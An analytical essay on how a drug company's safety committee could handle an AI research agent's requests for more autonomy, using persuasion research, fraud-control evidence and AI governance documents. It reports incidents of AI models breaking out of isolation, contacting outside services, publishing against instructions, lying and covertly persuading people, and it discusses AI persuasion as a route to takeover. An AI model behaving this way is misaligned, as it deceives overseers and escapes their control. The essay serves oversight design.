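Most of these experiments paid people to have a conversation meant to persuade them. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) instead gave 3,160 participants a chatbot for eight weeks and randomly assigned them to three groups. In the first group, the chatbot covertly argued against each participant's view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second group had an unmodified chatbot, and the third had the unmodified chatbot followed by one openly persuasive conversation.

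Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy, compared with 21 points for the single open conversation. On a finer scale of attitudes, the open conversation's effect was about ten times as large (0.36 against 0.034 standard deviations). The researchers conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force its users to sit through an argument.

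The chatbot could only try to persuade people when the topic came up, and people don't often discuss economic policy with a chatbot, so the result doesn't show that covert persuasion is weak whenever it happens. The research agent would have many more chances to bring up sign-offs, since every proposal it submits needs one.

The effects of persuasion fade, even when the persuasion is open. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that between 36 and 42 per cent of the immediate effect remained after a month. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy. The AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, while the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later. This fading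 is less reassuring when a committee votes in the same week it hears the argument, because the permission it grants could stay in force long after its members stop finding the argument persuasive.

### The dispute about the real world

Sceptics point out that AI systems can persuade people in experiments without having much visible effect on politics. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, found that seven leading models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements in survey experiments with 19,145 people. But Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, looked for effects of AI persuasion in the American midterm elections of November 2026 and found hardly any.

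Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans spent about 90 per cent of this, yet they lost heavily. Polls had underestimated their opponents by about four points in key races. One campaign that used chatbots to text voters got replies from only 1.7 per cent of them. OpenAI's first report on foreign influence operations that used its models described five, none of which reached a real audience of any size.

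Tadepalli argues that experiments make persuasion unusually easy because participants have agreed to listen and may not hold their opinions strongly. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) likewise thinks that the hard part is getting someone's attention. He cites an estimate that, once the cost of reaching people is included, AI persuasion costs between $48 and $75 per persuaded voter, a moderate saving compared with $100 for traditional methods.

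A simple calculation supports the sceptics by showing how little even an extremely persuasive chatbot can do for a campaign if most people ignore it. Suppose a campaign texts 100,000 voters and 1.7 per cent reply. Even if every reply led to a conversation as effective as the open one in the eight-week experiment, and 21 in every 100 of those people changed their minds, the campaign would gain only 357 supporters.

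But the election evidence has gaps. A party can lose for many reasons, and most of the money went to advertisements, which can't answer a viewer's objections. OpenAI's first report dates from 2024, when models were much weaker. Influence that nobody notices would also be missing from the record.

The research organisation Forethought has published both a cautious estimate of AI persuasiveness and a case for worry by the same author. In October, Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, placed AI somewhere between an average person and an average professional at persuasion, defined broadly to include building relationships and shaping what people think others believe, as well as winning arguments. Linch gave more weight to the lack of visible effects in the world than to the experiments, and criticised the donation study for its tiny sums.

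The same article gives a reason to think experiments can understate how persuasive AI systems are. In OpenAI's own test, contractors rated GPT-4o's arguments at about the 78th percentile of those written by users of a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. When researchers at Zurich secretly used the model on the forum itself, its accounts reached the 98th percentile. The model also lied freely, posing as a trauma counsellor on one account. The two tests measured different things, but a study that follows ethical rules may not show what a dishonest persuader could achieve.

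In *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion* (December 2026), Linch argues that an AI system would be worrying if it were clearly better than the best human politicians and diplomats at the things they already do, such as choosing which true facts to mention. It wouldn't need irresistible arguments or anything like hypnosis. Linch thinks AI systems are reasonably likely to reach that level soon, and that persuasion is central to many of the earliest ways an AI system might take control from people. Even without a takeover, such persuasion could leave people with false beliefs when they most need good judgement.

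The evidence for the forecast is mixed. A review of seven studies from 2023 to 2025 found AI systems only about as persuasive as people, and they have improved quickly since then. But the industries that depend on persuasion have adopted AI no faster than other office work has, which would be odd if it already outperformed their staff. Linch now thinks superhuman persuasion is somewhat less likely to arrive before AI systems can do AI research entirely on their own.

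Both sides are mostly arguing about large populations. The director and the committee have to read the agent's proposals, so the sceptics' best argument, that nobody has to listen, barely applies to them. The sceptics' other argument, that people hold firmer opinions outside experiments, may not apply well either, because few committees have a settled view on a permission nobody has requested before.

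### Do AI systems try to persuade without being told?

In nearly all of the experiments above, researchers told the AI to persuade people, so the results are weak evidence of what it would do by itself. In a UK test in summer 2026, a model tried to persuade an outside software maintainer to accept harmful code, according to the AI Security Institute's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026). The institute, a British government body, has since built a simulated test for such behaviour, and Levy and colleagues report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra showed a similar tendency to deceive users in that simulation.

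So at least some models will try to persuade people in order to finish a task, without being told to. One incident and one simulated test can't show how often this happens in ordinary work, or whether a model would do it to gain more autonomy. But even a low rate could matter. If an agent had a 1 in 1,000 chance of trying to mislead somebody in each task, independent of its other tasks, a company that gave it 2,000 tasks a year would have about an 86 per cent chance of at least one attempt in that year.

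Training and instructions also affect what a model will do. In the conspiracy experiments, telling the AI to provide only accurate information greatly weakened its case for the conspiracy, and one model, GPT-5.2, almost entirely refused to make that case. These results are encouraging, but refusing to promote a well-known conspiracy theory doesn't show that a model would present its own record fairly.

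The eight researchers Levy and colleagues surveyed disagreed widely, largely because they had different views of how well AI persuasion works in different settings.

### From voters and donors to a safety committee

A review board should be harder to persuade than a survey volunteer in some respects, because its members know the subject, can take their time and hear one another's objections. The AI systems' lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among participants who knew more about the policy and 7.0 points among those who knew less. That difference is modest, and a participant who knows something about a policy has much less expertise than a career toxicologist.

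Familiarity might make the agent more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues studied strangers, but note that messages between people who already know each other can be unusually effective. The committee has worked with its agent for months, and people can come to trust a language model considerably within a week. Gausen (2025), in *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, reports that people became most attached to AI systems that sought a relationship moderately, rather than strongly or not at all. A polite, helpful research agent may be closer to that moderate level than an openly affectionate chatbot.

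A modest effect on each member could change a committee's decision. Suppose each of five members has a 40 per cent chance of approving the agent's request, independently of the others, and a majority decides. The committee would then have about a 32 per cent chance of approving it. If covert argument added 1 percentage point to each member's chance, as in the eight-week experiment, the committee's chance would rise to 33 per cent. If one open conversation added 21 points, it would rise to 70 per cent. Nobody knows whether either effect would occur in a safety committee, but the example suggests that an open, well-argued request may deserve at least as much attention as hidden influence.

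None of these studies tests an offer of benefits in exchange for more autonomy. There appears to be no public record of a review body granting an AI system more autonomy in response to such an offer. That is only mildly reassuring, because a committee that accepted one would probably record it as an ordinary business decision.

The closest argument is theoretical. *Persuasion as Market Making* (Binder, 2026) argues that the easiest way to persuade people is to find something that really is in their interests and show them the evidence. Its example is Lyndon Johnson, who as Democratic leader in the US Senate arranged exchanges of committee seats that left senators better off and in his debt. Many disliked and distrusted him but still made the deals. An AI system could look for such deals among far more people, and use the access it gained from one to find the next.

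Honest offers of this kind can still be dangerous. Suppose 100 companies each have an agent that offers to save 10 weeks in return for more autonomy. Each time a company accepts, every company, including that one, loses 0.2 weeks, because the agents gain influence that people find hard to take back. A company that accepts is 9.8 weeks better off than if it had refused, whatever the others do. But if all 100 accept, each saves 10 weeks and loses 20.

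Binder thinks competition between AI systems might reduce what each could demand in return, although a system with a small lead might use that lead to find better deals and pull further ahead. His argument assumes the AI system wants power, and the research agent may not. If it does, the drug company's committee could check every claim, find that the promised year was real, and make the right decision for the company, but still add to a danger that no single company has a reason to prevent.

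## Rules for deciding whether to grant more autonomy

A safety committee can't make itself immune to persuasion, but it can decide in advance how to handle requests for autonomy. Each of the eight rules in the table addresses a weakness that fraudsters exploit or that has led institutions to make bad decisions.

| Rule | Weakness it answers |
|---|---|
| Judge safety before hearing the benefits | A large promise makes people accept weaker evidence of safety |
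| Count only benefits that independent verification has confirmed | The claimant controls the evidence |
| Write the criteria and stopping rules first | People explain away bad news after they have invested |
| Let people who did not approve the last step decide the next | People defend their own earlier decisions |
| Require two or more approvers, with no exception for seniority | One dominant person can override every control |
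| Impose a waiting period, and treat urgency as a reason to slow down | A deadline stops people from checking |
| Use staged grants that expire | Small permissions add up and nobody revisits them |
| Give dissenters a route around the decider | Staff who see a problem keep quiet |

The evidence for these rules comes mostly from fraud control, auditing and medicine, and no one appears to have tested all eight on requests from AI systems.

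### How far to trust the fraud figures

*Occupational Fraud 2026*, from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, covers 2,402 cases in which people cheated the organisations they worked for. The median loss was $104,000, and a typical fraud lasted 12 months before anyone detected it.

According to *New Report Sheds Light on Recent Fraud Trends*, by the accounting firm Porte Brown, the median fraud loss was 55 per cent lower in organisations where managers reviewed the work, 53 per cent lower where software monitored the data and 50 per cent lower where auditors made surprise visits. But it was also 50 per cent lower where there was a formal code of conduct. A code seems unlikely to prevent as much fraud as surprise audits do. Well-run organisations probably tend to have both, and lose less for other reasons too.

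The way examiners find cases could also distort these figures. If surprise audits uncover many petty thefts that would otherwise go unnoticed, the median loss falls even if the audits prevent no large frauds. The sample leaves out organisations where a control deterred people from attempting fraud. The figures are a reason to take these controls seriously, but they don't show that surprise audits would halve an organisation's losses.

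### Keep the offer away from the safety review

The bigger the promised benefit, the less certain a committee needs to be that granting more autonomy is safe. Someone who doesn't know what was promised should therefore estimate the probability that it is safe. Similarly, the people who judge whether a patient in a drug trial has improved often don't know whether that patient received the drug, because hope could affect their judgement.

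The drug company could split each request into two documents. The first would list what the agent wants to control, including instruments, chemicals, money and hours. The second would describe what the company would get in return, and the toxicologist would see it only after writing down her estimate.

If everyone at the company has already heard about the promised benefits, no one there can estimate the risks without that promise in mind, so an estimate from outside may be better. A reviewer who sees only the risks may also become too cautious, because she gains nothing from granting more autonomy. She should therefore estimate the risks and leave the decision to the committee.

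The benefit the agent claims needs a separate check. To confirm how much cash a company has, auditors write to its bank, because the company could have altered the statements it gives them. Similarly, someone independent of the agent could choose a sample of its time trials, repeat them, and take the timings directly from the instruments.

A strict committee would count unconfirmed benefits as zero, so the agent would gain nothing by exaggerating them. But this rule would block any new idea that nobody can test in advance. A reasonable compromise is to discount unconfirmed claims heavily until a small trial provides better evidence.

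Verification also fails when nobody has to act on the result, as happened when the SEC checked on Madoff. If an outside test contradicts the claims in a request, the company could suspend the request until someone other than the agent has explained the difference.

### Decide in advance what would end the permission

Many large drug trials have an independent board of doctors and statisticians who monitor the results as they come in. The company running the trial does not see these interim results. The board can recommend stopping the trial under guidelines written before it began.

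In late 2006, Pfizer's chief executive told investors that torcetrapib, a new cholesterol drug, would be one of the most important medicines of its generation. Two days later, Pfizer followed the advice of the trial's monitoring board and announced the end of a trial with about 15,000 patients. In the group taking torcetrapib, 82 patients had died, compared with 51 in the other group. One case can't show how often boards get such decisions right, but it shows that a company can quickly give up a very large expected benefit when outsiders hold the evidence.

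Monitoring boards have weaknesses too. The company usually pays the members, and they see only the deaths and illnesses that doctors report. Trials that stop early because a drug seems to work tend to overstate its benefit, since a lucky run of results can trigger the decision. A committee that expands the agent's permission after one excellent week makes the same mistake of acting on results that may be luck.

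For the research agent, the committee might write that the permission ends if:

- the agent uses a material that is not on an agreed list
- the instrument logs have a gap that nobody can explain
- the chemicals in the store don't match the agent's reports
- the agent has saved less than a day of work after four weeks.

Studies of product managers suggest that committing in advance to conditions for stopping helps people stop, but only if nobody can quietly waive those conditions. Heartland's limit on wire transfers did little good because staff ignored it. The research director should therefore not be able to change the conditions while the permission is in effect.

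An agent could also follow the wording of a rule while defeating its purpose. If the permission ends when the agent reports a toxic product, the agent can keep the permission by not identifying what it made. The committee should keep the right to end the permission for reasons it did not anticipate.

### Change the deciders, and require more than one

Experiments on escalation suggest that people who made the last decision may be worse at judging the next one, although the evidence is mixed. US auditing rules reflect a similar concern by requiring the partner who leads a listed company's audit to hand over to someone else after five years.

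In ACFE's cases, the median loss was $200,000 when the fraudster had worked for the organisation for more than ten years and $50,000 when they had worked there for less than one. Trust may not explain the whole difference, because long-serving staff usually have more access too. An agent that has worked in the laboratory for years may be similar, because it will probably have gained permissions as well as trust.

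New reviewers know less about the project, and they may adopt their predecessors' loyalties. The previous panel should give them the raw record, including rejected proposals and failed experiments, but not a recommendation. A small company may need to borrow reviewers from another site.

Requiring two approvers protects against one person's bad judgement or dishonesty. Exempting senior people from this rule is dangerous because they can do the most damage. In ACFE's study, the median loss was $475,000 when the fraudster was an owner or executive and $50,000 when the fraudster was an ordinary employee. According to the accounting firm PBMares, overriding existing controls accounted for 19 per cent of the cases.

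The approvers also have to be independent of each other, unlike those at Heartland, because people acting together can defeat a control that relies on one of them to catch another. Frauds by three or more people had a median loss of $324,000, compared with $55,000 for those by one person, though this may be because large thefts need more accomplices.

Approvers can make the same mistake without conspiring. Suppose each of them misses 20 per cent of unsafe requests. If their mistakes are independent, two approvers will both miss only 4 per cent. But if a misleading report fools everyone who reads it for 10 per cent of unsafe requests, and only their other mistakes are independent, two approvers will both miss about 11 per cent. Adding a third reduces this only to about 10 per cent. The committee would prevent more of these misses by giving its second approver different evidence than by adding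 a third approver.

Extra approvers also turn down more safe requests. If each wrongly refuses 10 per cent of safe requests, and they decide independently, two approvers will together block 19 per cent of them.

### Make urgent requests wait

Fraudsters invent deadlines because a victim who waits might check the story or talk to someone. Since October 2024, British banks that reasonably suspect fraud have been able to delay a payment for up to 72 hours beyond the usual limit while they investigate. Lawmakers evidently thought the delay was worth the burden on honest customers, but that is weaker evidence that delays work than a measured fall in losses would be.

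A delay helps only if someone uses it to check the request. At Heartland, Hanes sent his ten transfers over more than five weeks, so a three-day hold on each would have changed little unless someone outside his control had asked questions during the hold.

Waiting may also weaken the effect of persuasion. In the earlier example, one open conversation raised a five-member committee's chance of approving a request from 32 to 70 per cent. If roughly 40 per cent of the effect on each member remained a month later, as in the experiments on political opinions, that chance would fall to about 47 per cent. Nobody has tested whether the effect fades at the same rate for opinions about permissions. Good arguments fade from memory too, so the committee should reread the evidence before it votes.

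Anyone in the laboratory should be able to stop the agent at once without permission, but there should always be a waiting period before it gets new powers. If a real emergency requires a faster decision, a scientist can approve the individual experiment that day without expanding the agent's powers.

The agent could get around a waiting period by filing requests long before it needs them, or the committee could let the two weeks pass without doing anything. So the company should assign someone to check the deadline with a source the agent doesn't control.

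### Staged grants

A staged grant gives autonomy in small, reversible steps, each of which has an end date and requires a new decision. Drug development works in much the same way. A new medicine is usually tested on a few dozen people, then hundreds, then thousands, and good results at one stage don't automatically start the next.

Granting autonomy in stages can lower the required probability of safety, L / (L + B), by reducing the possible loss (L). But granting it for a shorter time is not enough. The table uses the earlier estimates for the promised year, which were a discounted benefit (B) of 6.7 weeks and a loss equivalent to 99 weeks. It assumes that the benefit accumulates evenly over the year, and that an agent limited to harmless materials could do half the work and waste at most a week.

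| Permission | B | L | Required probability of safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year, all experiments | 6.7 weeks | 99 weeks | 94% |
| One month, all experiments | 0.56 weeks | 99 weeks | 99% |
| One month, harmless materials only | 0.28 weeks | 1 week | 78% |

A one-month trial with the full chemical store is harder to justify than a whole year, because the agent could still cause the entire loss in one night while the company would get only a twelfth of the benefit. A committee that was 80 per cent sure of the agent's safety should refuse both of these permissions but could approve a trial with limited materials. That trial would also show whether the promised saving is real, which the table does not count.

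OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company gave some of its staff limited use of a model that could work on its own for long periods. When the model began getting round its restrictions, OpenAI paused access and built new tests from what had gone wrong. It then replayed some of the earlier situations with better monitoring, which caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and restored limited access. OpenAI reports no serious circumvention in the several weeks after that. This is the company's own account of a short period, but it shows that an organisation can withdraw access and restore it only after testing better safeguards.

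Expiry dates fail when renewal becomes routine, and they give an agent more chances to ask for autonomy. Suppose a committee has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly approving a dangerous expansion each time it considers one. If the decisions are independent, an agent that applies every month has about a 46 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in a year. The committee could refuse to reconsider a request unless there is new evidence. It should also look at everything the agent can already do, so that it doesn't approve five small permissions separately without considering their combined effect.

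### Give dissenters a route around the decider

Tips exposed 43 per cent of the frauds in ACFE's study, nearly three times as many as the next most common method. Employees supplied 55 per cent of the tips, exposing nearly a quarter of all the detected frauds, and customers and vendors together supplied almost a third of the tips. This suggests that the people around a fraud often know something the auditors don't. It doesn't show how many frauds a telephone hotline would expose, since some of these people would have spoken up without one.

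In the drug company, these people include the technicians who clean the instruments and the firms that deliver the chemicals. They need to be able to report to somebody who neither approved the permission nor gains from it, such as the chair of the board's audit committee. The research director should not be able to find out who complained.

A way to report concerns is of little use if nobody has to respond, as the six complaints about Madoff showed. However, someone who dislikes the agent or fears for their job could send in one objection after another. The company could require a written answer to every report, but suspend the permission only when a report describes a specific danger or contradicts the agent's record.

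### The request, from start to decision

Suppose the agent now submits its original request to end all sign-offs, promising the drug a year sooner and warning that a rival is about to file for approval. The two-week waiting period begins that day.

The committee's secretary removes the promise and the warning from the request, then sends the rest to the toxicologist and to a security engineer who doesn't report to the research director. Each separately concludes that the agent is about 80 per cent likely to be safe with full control of the laboratory, and estimates the worst it could do.

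Meanwhile, someone in the legal department looks up the rival's main trial in a public registry and finds that it is still recruiting patients. The rival is therefore unlikely to file soon, and the deadline no longer applies. The agent didn't necessarily lie, because it may have relied on an old news report.

The committee writes its stopping rules before it opens the document about benefits. An outside laboratory would need six weeks to check the time trials, so for now the members count the promised year as only 6.7 weeks. They refuse to end all sign-offs, which would require 94 per cent confidence in the agent's safety.

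They consider a smaller permission instead. For 28 nights, the agent may run experiments with 40 harmless materials that a technician has locked into the machine. It can't order anything or open the main store, and its access ends automatically after the last night. The smaller permission needs only 78 per cent confidence. The toxicologist and the engineer both sign it. The director may argue for it but has no vote.

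In the third week, a technician tells the audit chair that the night experiments leave the instruments dirty and that the morning shift spends an hour cleaning them. The agent has not counted this hour in any of its reports. With cleaning included, the saving is about half of what the agent claimed.

A new panel makes the next decision. The agent stayed within its limits, and the saving is smaller than promised but still worthwhile. The panel renews the permission for another four weeks, adds cleaning to the calculation and turns down a request to order chemicals. It doesn't need to decide whether the agent left out the cleaning deliberately, because neither answer would justify giving the agent more control yet.

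### What companies and governments do now

OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk* in November 2026, after one of its research models broke out of isolation in July and got into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. According to a Japanese news report on the document, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a model must pass a safety review before it moves from isolated research to staff use, and another before public release. The move to staff use is a large one because the model can then reach the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code.

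The same report describes how OpenAI stops a model. On 20 September, an agent in training found a way to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the work didn't stop until about two and a half hours after that. Research work at OpenAI now stops automatically if monitoring detects internet access, and OpenAI can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. Output also stops if the control system itself fails. Putting an expiry date on a permission works in a similar way, because the agent loses access unless somebody renews it.

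OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* also says that developers should need structured safety documents before continuing certain kinds of advanced training. Ideally these would be safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. But OpenAI calls safety cases "an aspirational north star", so requiring them before training continues is more a goal than a settled practice.

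OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework* keeps the final decision inside the company. An internal advisory group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders can approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the leaders. Those leaders would also gain from a successful release. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four outside organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, would evaluate its models and safeguards under conflict-of-interest rules. OpenAI's chief executive had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but the pilot appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

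The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six American companies signed in September 2026, is broader but less detailed. The companies have agreed to form internal safety teams, hire external auditors and announce a plan for technical controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum standards for those controls, and they aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. These commitments are voluntary, and the accord sets no deadline for the auditors to finish, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

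An auditor also depends on the company that hires it. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the AI auditors. She has a commercial interest in the answer because her firm sells accredited AI assurance, but the question still matters. Madoff, for example, used his SEC examinations to reassure investors.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that the people who supervise high-risk AI systems be able to understand a system's limits, remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, disregard its output and stop it. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, two people generally have to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The EU's "digital omnibus" amendments delay the high-risk rules from August 2026 to December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The research agent would probably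 fall outside Article 14, because the Act exempts systems developed solely for scientific research and its list of high-risk uses does not include running a laboratory.

| Rule | OpenAI | White House Accord | Article 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety before benefits | Partly: separate safety reviews | No | No |
| Only confirmed benefits | No | No | No |
| Criteria and stopping rules first | Partly | Partly: minimum standards due in January | No |
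| New people decide the next step | No | No | No |
| Two approvers, no exception for seniority | No: leaders can reject advice | No | Only for remote biometric identification |
| Waiting period | No | No | No |
| Staged grants that expire | Partly: stages, but no expiry dates | No | No |
| Route around the decider | Partly: any employee can propose disclosing an incident | No | No |

These entries are judgements based on what the companies and lawmakers have published, and OpenAI may have internal rules that it hasn't described. None of the three is a process for deciding on a request like the agent's, so some gaps are unsurprising. The second row matters most when the promised benefit is large. OpenAI's assessors and the Accord's auditors look at safety, but neither scheme requires anyone to check whether a promised benefit is real.

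### What caution costs

If giving the agent more autonomy really would bring the drug a year sooner, refusing makes patients wait that extra year, and some may die waiting. Those deaths are as real as the ones an unsafe agent might cause, but they are harder to see because nobody writes an incident report when a drug arrives late.

A delay slows the project much less than a refusal, because work with sign-offs continues during the review. Suppose the rest of the project would take 208 weeks with sign-offs and 156 without. If the review takes eight weeks and the committee then approves everything, the company finishes in 158 weeks. The patients wait two weeks longer than if the committee had agreed at once.

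The larger drawback is that the committee will sometimes refuse requests that were safe and useful. The company could reduce these mistakes by keeping a list of refused requests and having an outside laboratory test some of the agent's claims later. If most of the refused requests turn out to have been safe and useful, the committee has been too strict. Without such a list, the committee will learn only from the permissions that went wrong, and will tend to become more cautious each year.

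### When rivals move first

A company that follows these rules may lose to one that doesn't. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI has similarly argued that an AI developer that holds back alone can lose ground. OpenAI proposes that developers agree on shared limits and show that their safeguards are adequate before crossing each one. The proposal doesn't specify where the limits would be or how a company would pass the checks.

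Staged grants answer part of this objection, since the drug company can start using its agent within weeks without granting it full autonomy. A rival that grants everything at once gains a lead only if its agent works and nothing goes badly wrong. That will sometimes happen, and the careful company will come second. Shared rules would help most in those cases, because they would remove the penalty for being careful. They would also limit the danger that many separate bargains, each good for the company that makes it, leave everyone worse off.

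### Could refusing AI systems cause the conflict?

In *Consider granting AIs freedom*, Barnett (2024) argues that refusing to grant AIs more autonomy also has dangers. He expects some AI agents to have goals that people don't share long before those agents are powerful enough to take over. Their makers could change them or shut them down, so they would want more freedom. If they had no legal way to get it, they would have a reason to hide their goals and deceive people. Giving them some rights, such as owning property and making contracts, would let them pursue many goals openly.

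Barnett's example is an AI that wants only to make paperclips. If it is about as capable as a person, stealing is a poor strategy because its makers might catch and deactivate it. If it can own property, it can buy wire and make paperclips without cheating anyone. He doesn't want to grant every right an AI asks for, and he thinks controls and rights can work together.

Steven Byrnes, replying to the essay, compares the argument to giving burglars money so they won't have to sneak in at night. He argues that whatever limits people set, an AI that wants something beyond them will look for a way around them. The paperclip-maker would get more paperclips if it could own property, but might get even more by also secretly starting a pandemic. Barnett answers that people with very different aims usually cooperate because laws make it in their interest, and that few agents would have aims that require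 harming others. Byrnes thinks Barnett underestimates how much people want to fit in with those around them, a desire a powerful AI might not have.

There is little evidence to settle this. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* describes an experiment in which researchers gave Claude 3 Opus, an older Anthropic model, a chance to object to a task instead of deceiving them. The offer included up to $4,000 for causes the model chose, and the model accepted more than 75 per cent of the time. But offering money made no more difference than offering to take its objection to the person responsible for model welfare at Anthropic. If this holds for newer models, offering to pass on their objections may work as well as offering payment, and it costs very little.

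Deals can also backfire. According to the same article, an AI that expects a reward for evidence of its own past scheming might scheme so that it has evidence to offer. Similarly, a committee that grants permissions to keep its agent cooperative could teach the agent that it can get more permissions by threatening not to cooperate.

Barnett's proposal is also compatible with keeping the sign-offs. A human chemist can own a house and sign contracts but still needs approval to work with a toxic gas. His argument does suggest that an honest agent should have a fair way to ask for more autonomy. The company can give written reasons for a refusal, set a date for the next review and avoid treating the request itself as misconduct. This gives the agent less reason to go around the committee, but a deceptive agent would still behave well until it received the permission it was waiting for.

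### Steps that cannot be undone

Granting autonomy in stages limits the possible loss, so it helps least when even a small step could do permanent damage. Withdrawing a permission doesn't recapture a gas that has escaped, contain a pathogen that has spread or stop a copy of an AI system already running somewhere else.

One of the incidents at OpenAI was a mild example. The company had told its model to post some results only to an internal channel, but the model got around its restrictions and published them on a public website. Staff quickly closed the submission, but other people had already seen the technique and used it in their own work. The technique was only a faster way to train a small language model, but closing the submission would have been just as ineffective if the model had published a recipe for a toxin.

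For such steps, shortening the permission doesn't reduce L, so the committee needs very strong evidence of safety. It can often avoid the problem by keeping sign-offs for those steps alone. Suppose 60 of the agent's 2,000 experiments a year could produce something dangerous. If each takes 15 minutes to review, a scientist could check all 60 in 15 hours, which would take very little away from the promised year. But someone other than the agent has to identify those 60, and nobody can always tell beforehand which experiments could produce something dangerous.

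## Warnings, training and AI assistants for reviewers

Even with the best rules, a reviewer still has to read the agent's request and decide what to believe. Fraud researchers have tried to make people harder to mislead with warnings and training, and AI researchers have recently tried giving people a second AI system as an adviser. None of the trials involved a committee deciding how much autonomy to give an AI.

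### Warning people before the pitch

Scheibe and colleagues (2014) tested warnings on 895 Americans whom postal investigators had identified as fraud victims. Volunteers phoned them and warned some about the scam the researchers would later imitate, warned others about a different scam, and asked a control group questions about television. Two or four weeks later, a caller told each person that they qualified for a federal grant and that his company would charge $279 to help them apply. The Stanford Center on Longevity's *Forewarning Reduces Fraud Susceptibility in Vulnerable Consumers* explains that he asked them only to accept a package containing information and an invoice, whereas a real fraudster would have asked for a bank account number.

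Both warnings made people less likely to accept without reservation. The warning about the same scam also led more people to refuse outright, but it worked only in the group tested after two weeks. The warning about a different scam still worked after four weeks, but it increased the number who accepted while expressing doubts. That would be little help to the drug company, because the permission would still be granted.

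These people had lost money before and received a personal call, so they may have been unusually willing to listen. A mass message had less success. Jensen, Gerlings and Ferwerda (2024), in *Do Awareness Campaigns Reduce Financial Fraud?*, studied a Danish bank that warned customers over 40 about callers who ask for personal information. They compared 247 fraud victims with 1,200 other customers, using data from before and after the message, and found no evidence that it reduced fraud. Most of the frauds involved the kind of phone call the bank had warned about, though the study could have missed a small effect.

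Even a warning that arrives at the right moment can fail. In *Mental States*, a small interview study of scam victims, about 53 per cent saw a warning from the payment platform while paying. About 35 per cent skipped it, and about 12 per cent asked the scammer why it appeared. A research director would make the same mistake as this last group if he read a warning about invented deadlines and then asked the agent whether its deadline was real.

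### Teaching people the tactics

Burke, Kieffer and colleagues (2021), in *Can Educational Interventions Reduce Susceptibility to Financial Fraud?*, tested a short lesson on how fraud works in general. They randomly assigned 1,976 American adults to a three-minute video, the same material as text, or no lesson. The lesson covered five tactics: promising huge returns, posing as an expert, claiming that many others have already joined, creating urgency, and giving small gifts so that people feel obliged. Everyone then rated how likely they were to invest in two fraudulent offers and one honest one, from 1 (not at all likely) to 10.

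| | No lesson | Text | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interest in the fraudulent offers | 5.41 | 3.03 | 3.21 |
| Interest in the honest offer | 5.14 | 4.51 | 4.80 |
| Expected chance of losing money on the fraudulent offers | 28.8% | 55.7% | 54.6% |
| Expected chance of losing money on the honest offer | 32.4% | 36.4% | 35.5% |

Without a lesson, people slightly preferred the frauds to the honest offer. The lessons cut interest in the frauds by more than two points and in the honest offer by 0.3 to 0.6 points. They made people a little more suspicious of honest offers, but mostly helped them tell honest offers from frauds.

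Six months later, people who had received only the first lesson were no better than the control group at spotting frauds. People who had also received a reminder after three months were still better than the control group, and they were no less interested in honest offers. People with more financial knowledge benefited more, which is encouraging for a committee of experts. But nobody risked any money, and the first test came immediately after the lesson.

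The honest offer may also have been unusually easy to recognise, because it came word for word from a large brokerage firm, while the frauds used several of the tactics covered in the lesson. An honest research agent might well promise a large benefit and mention a real deadline, and a committee taught to distrust both could turn down a good proposal. *The Scammers’ Psychological Warfare* describes this problem in a Kenyan study, where tips on spotting fraudulent text messages helped people catch more frauds but also led them to flag more genuine messages as fraudulent.

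The same review describes a training programme in which people labelled emails and websites as real or fake and immediately learned whether they were right. Written tips also helped at first, but only the people who had practised were still better at spotting fakes two to three weeks later.

### Showing people that they can be fooled

Many people see no need for such lessons. In a survey of 2,000 adults, 83 per cent thought other people were more likely to be scammed than they were (cited in FTC Scams Against Older Adults Advisory Group, *A Review of Scam Prevention Messaging Research*, 2024).

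Sagarin and colleagues (2002), in *Dispelling the Illusion of Invulnerability*, taught people to distinguish advertisements that used a genuine authority from those that used a bogus one, such as a celebrity posing as an expert. The training made deceptive advertisements less persuasive and honest ones more persuasive. It produced the most resistance when the researchers first showed people that a deceptive advertisement had just fooled them. According to a summary by the Stanford Center on Longevity, Sagarin and Cialdini argue in a later chapter that this is because people who don't think they are vulnerable fail to take in warnings and have little motivation to learn.

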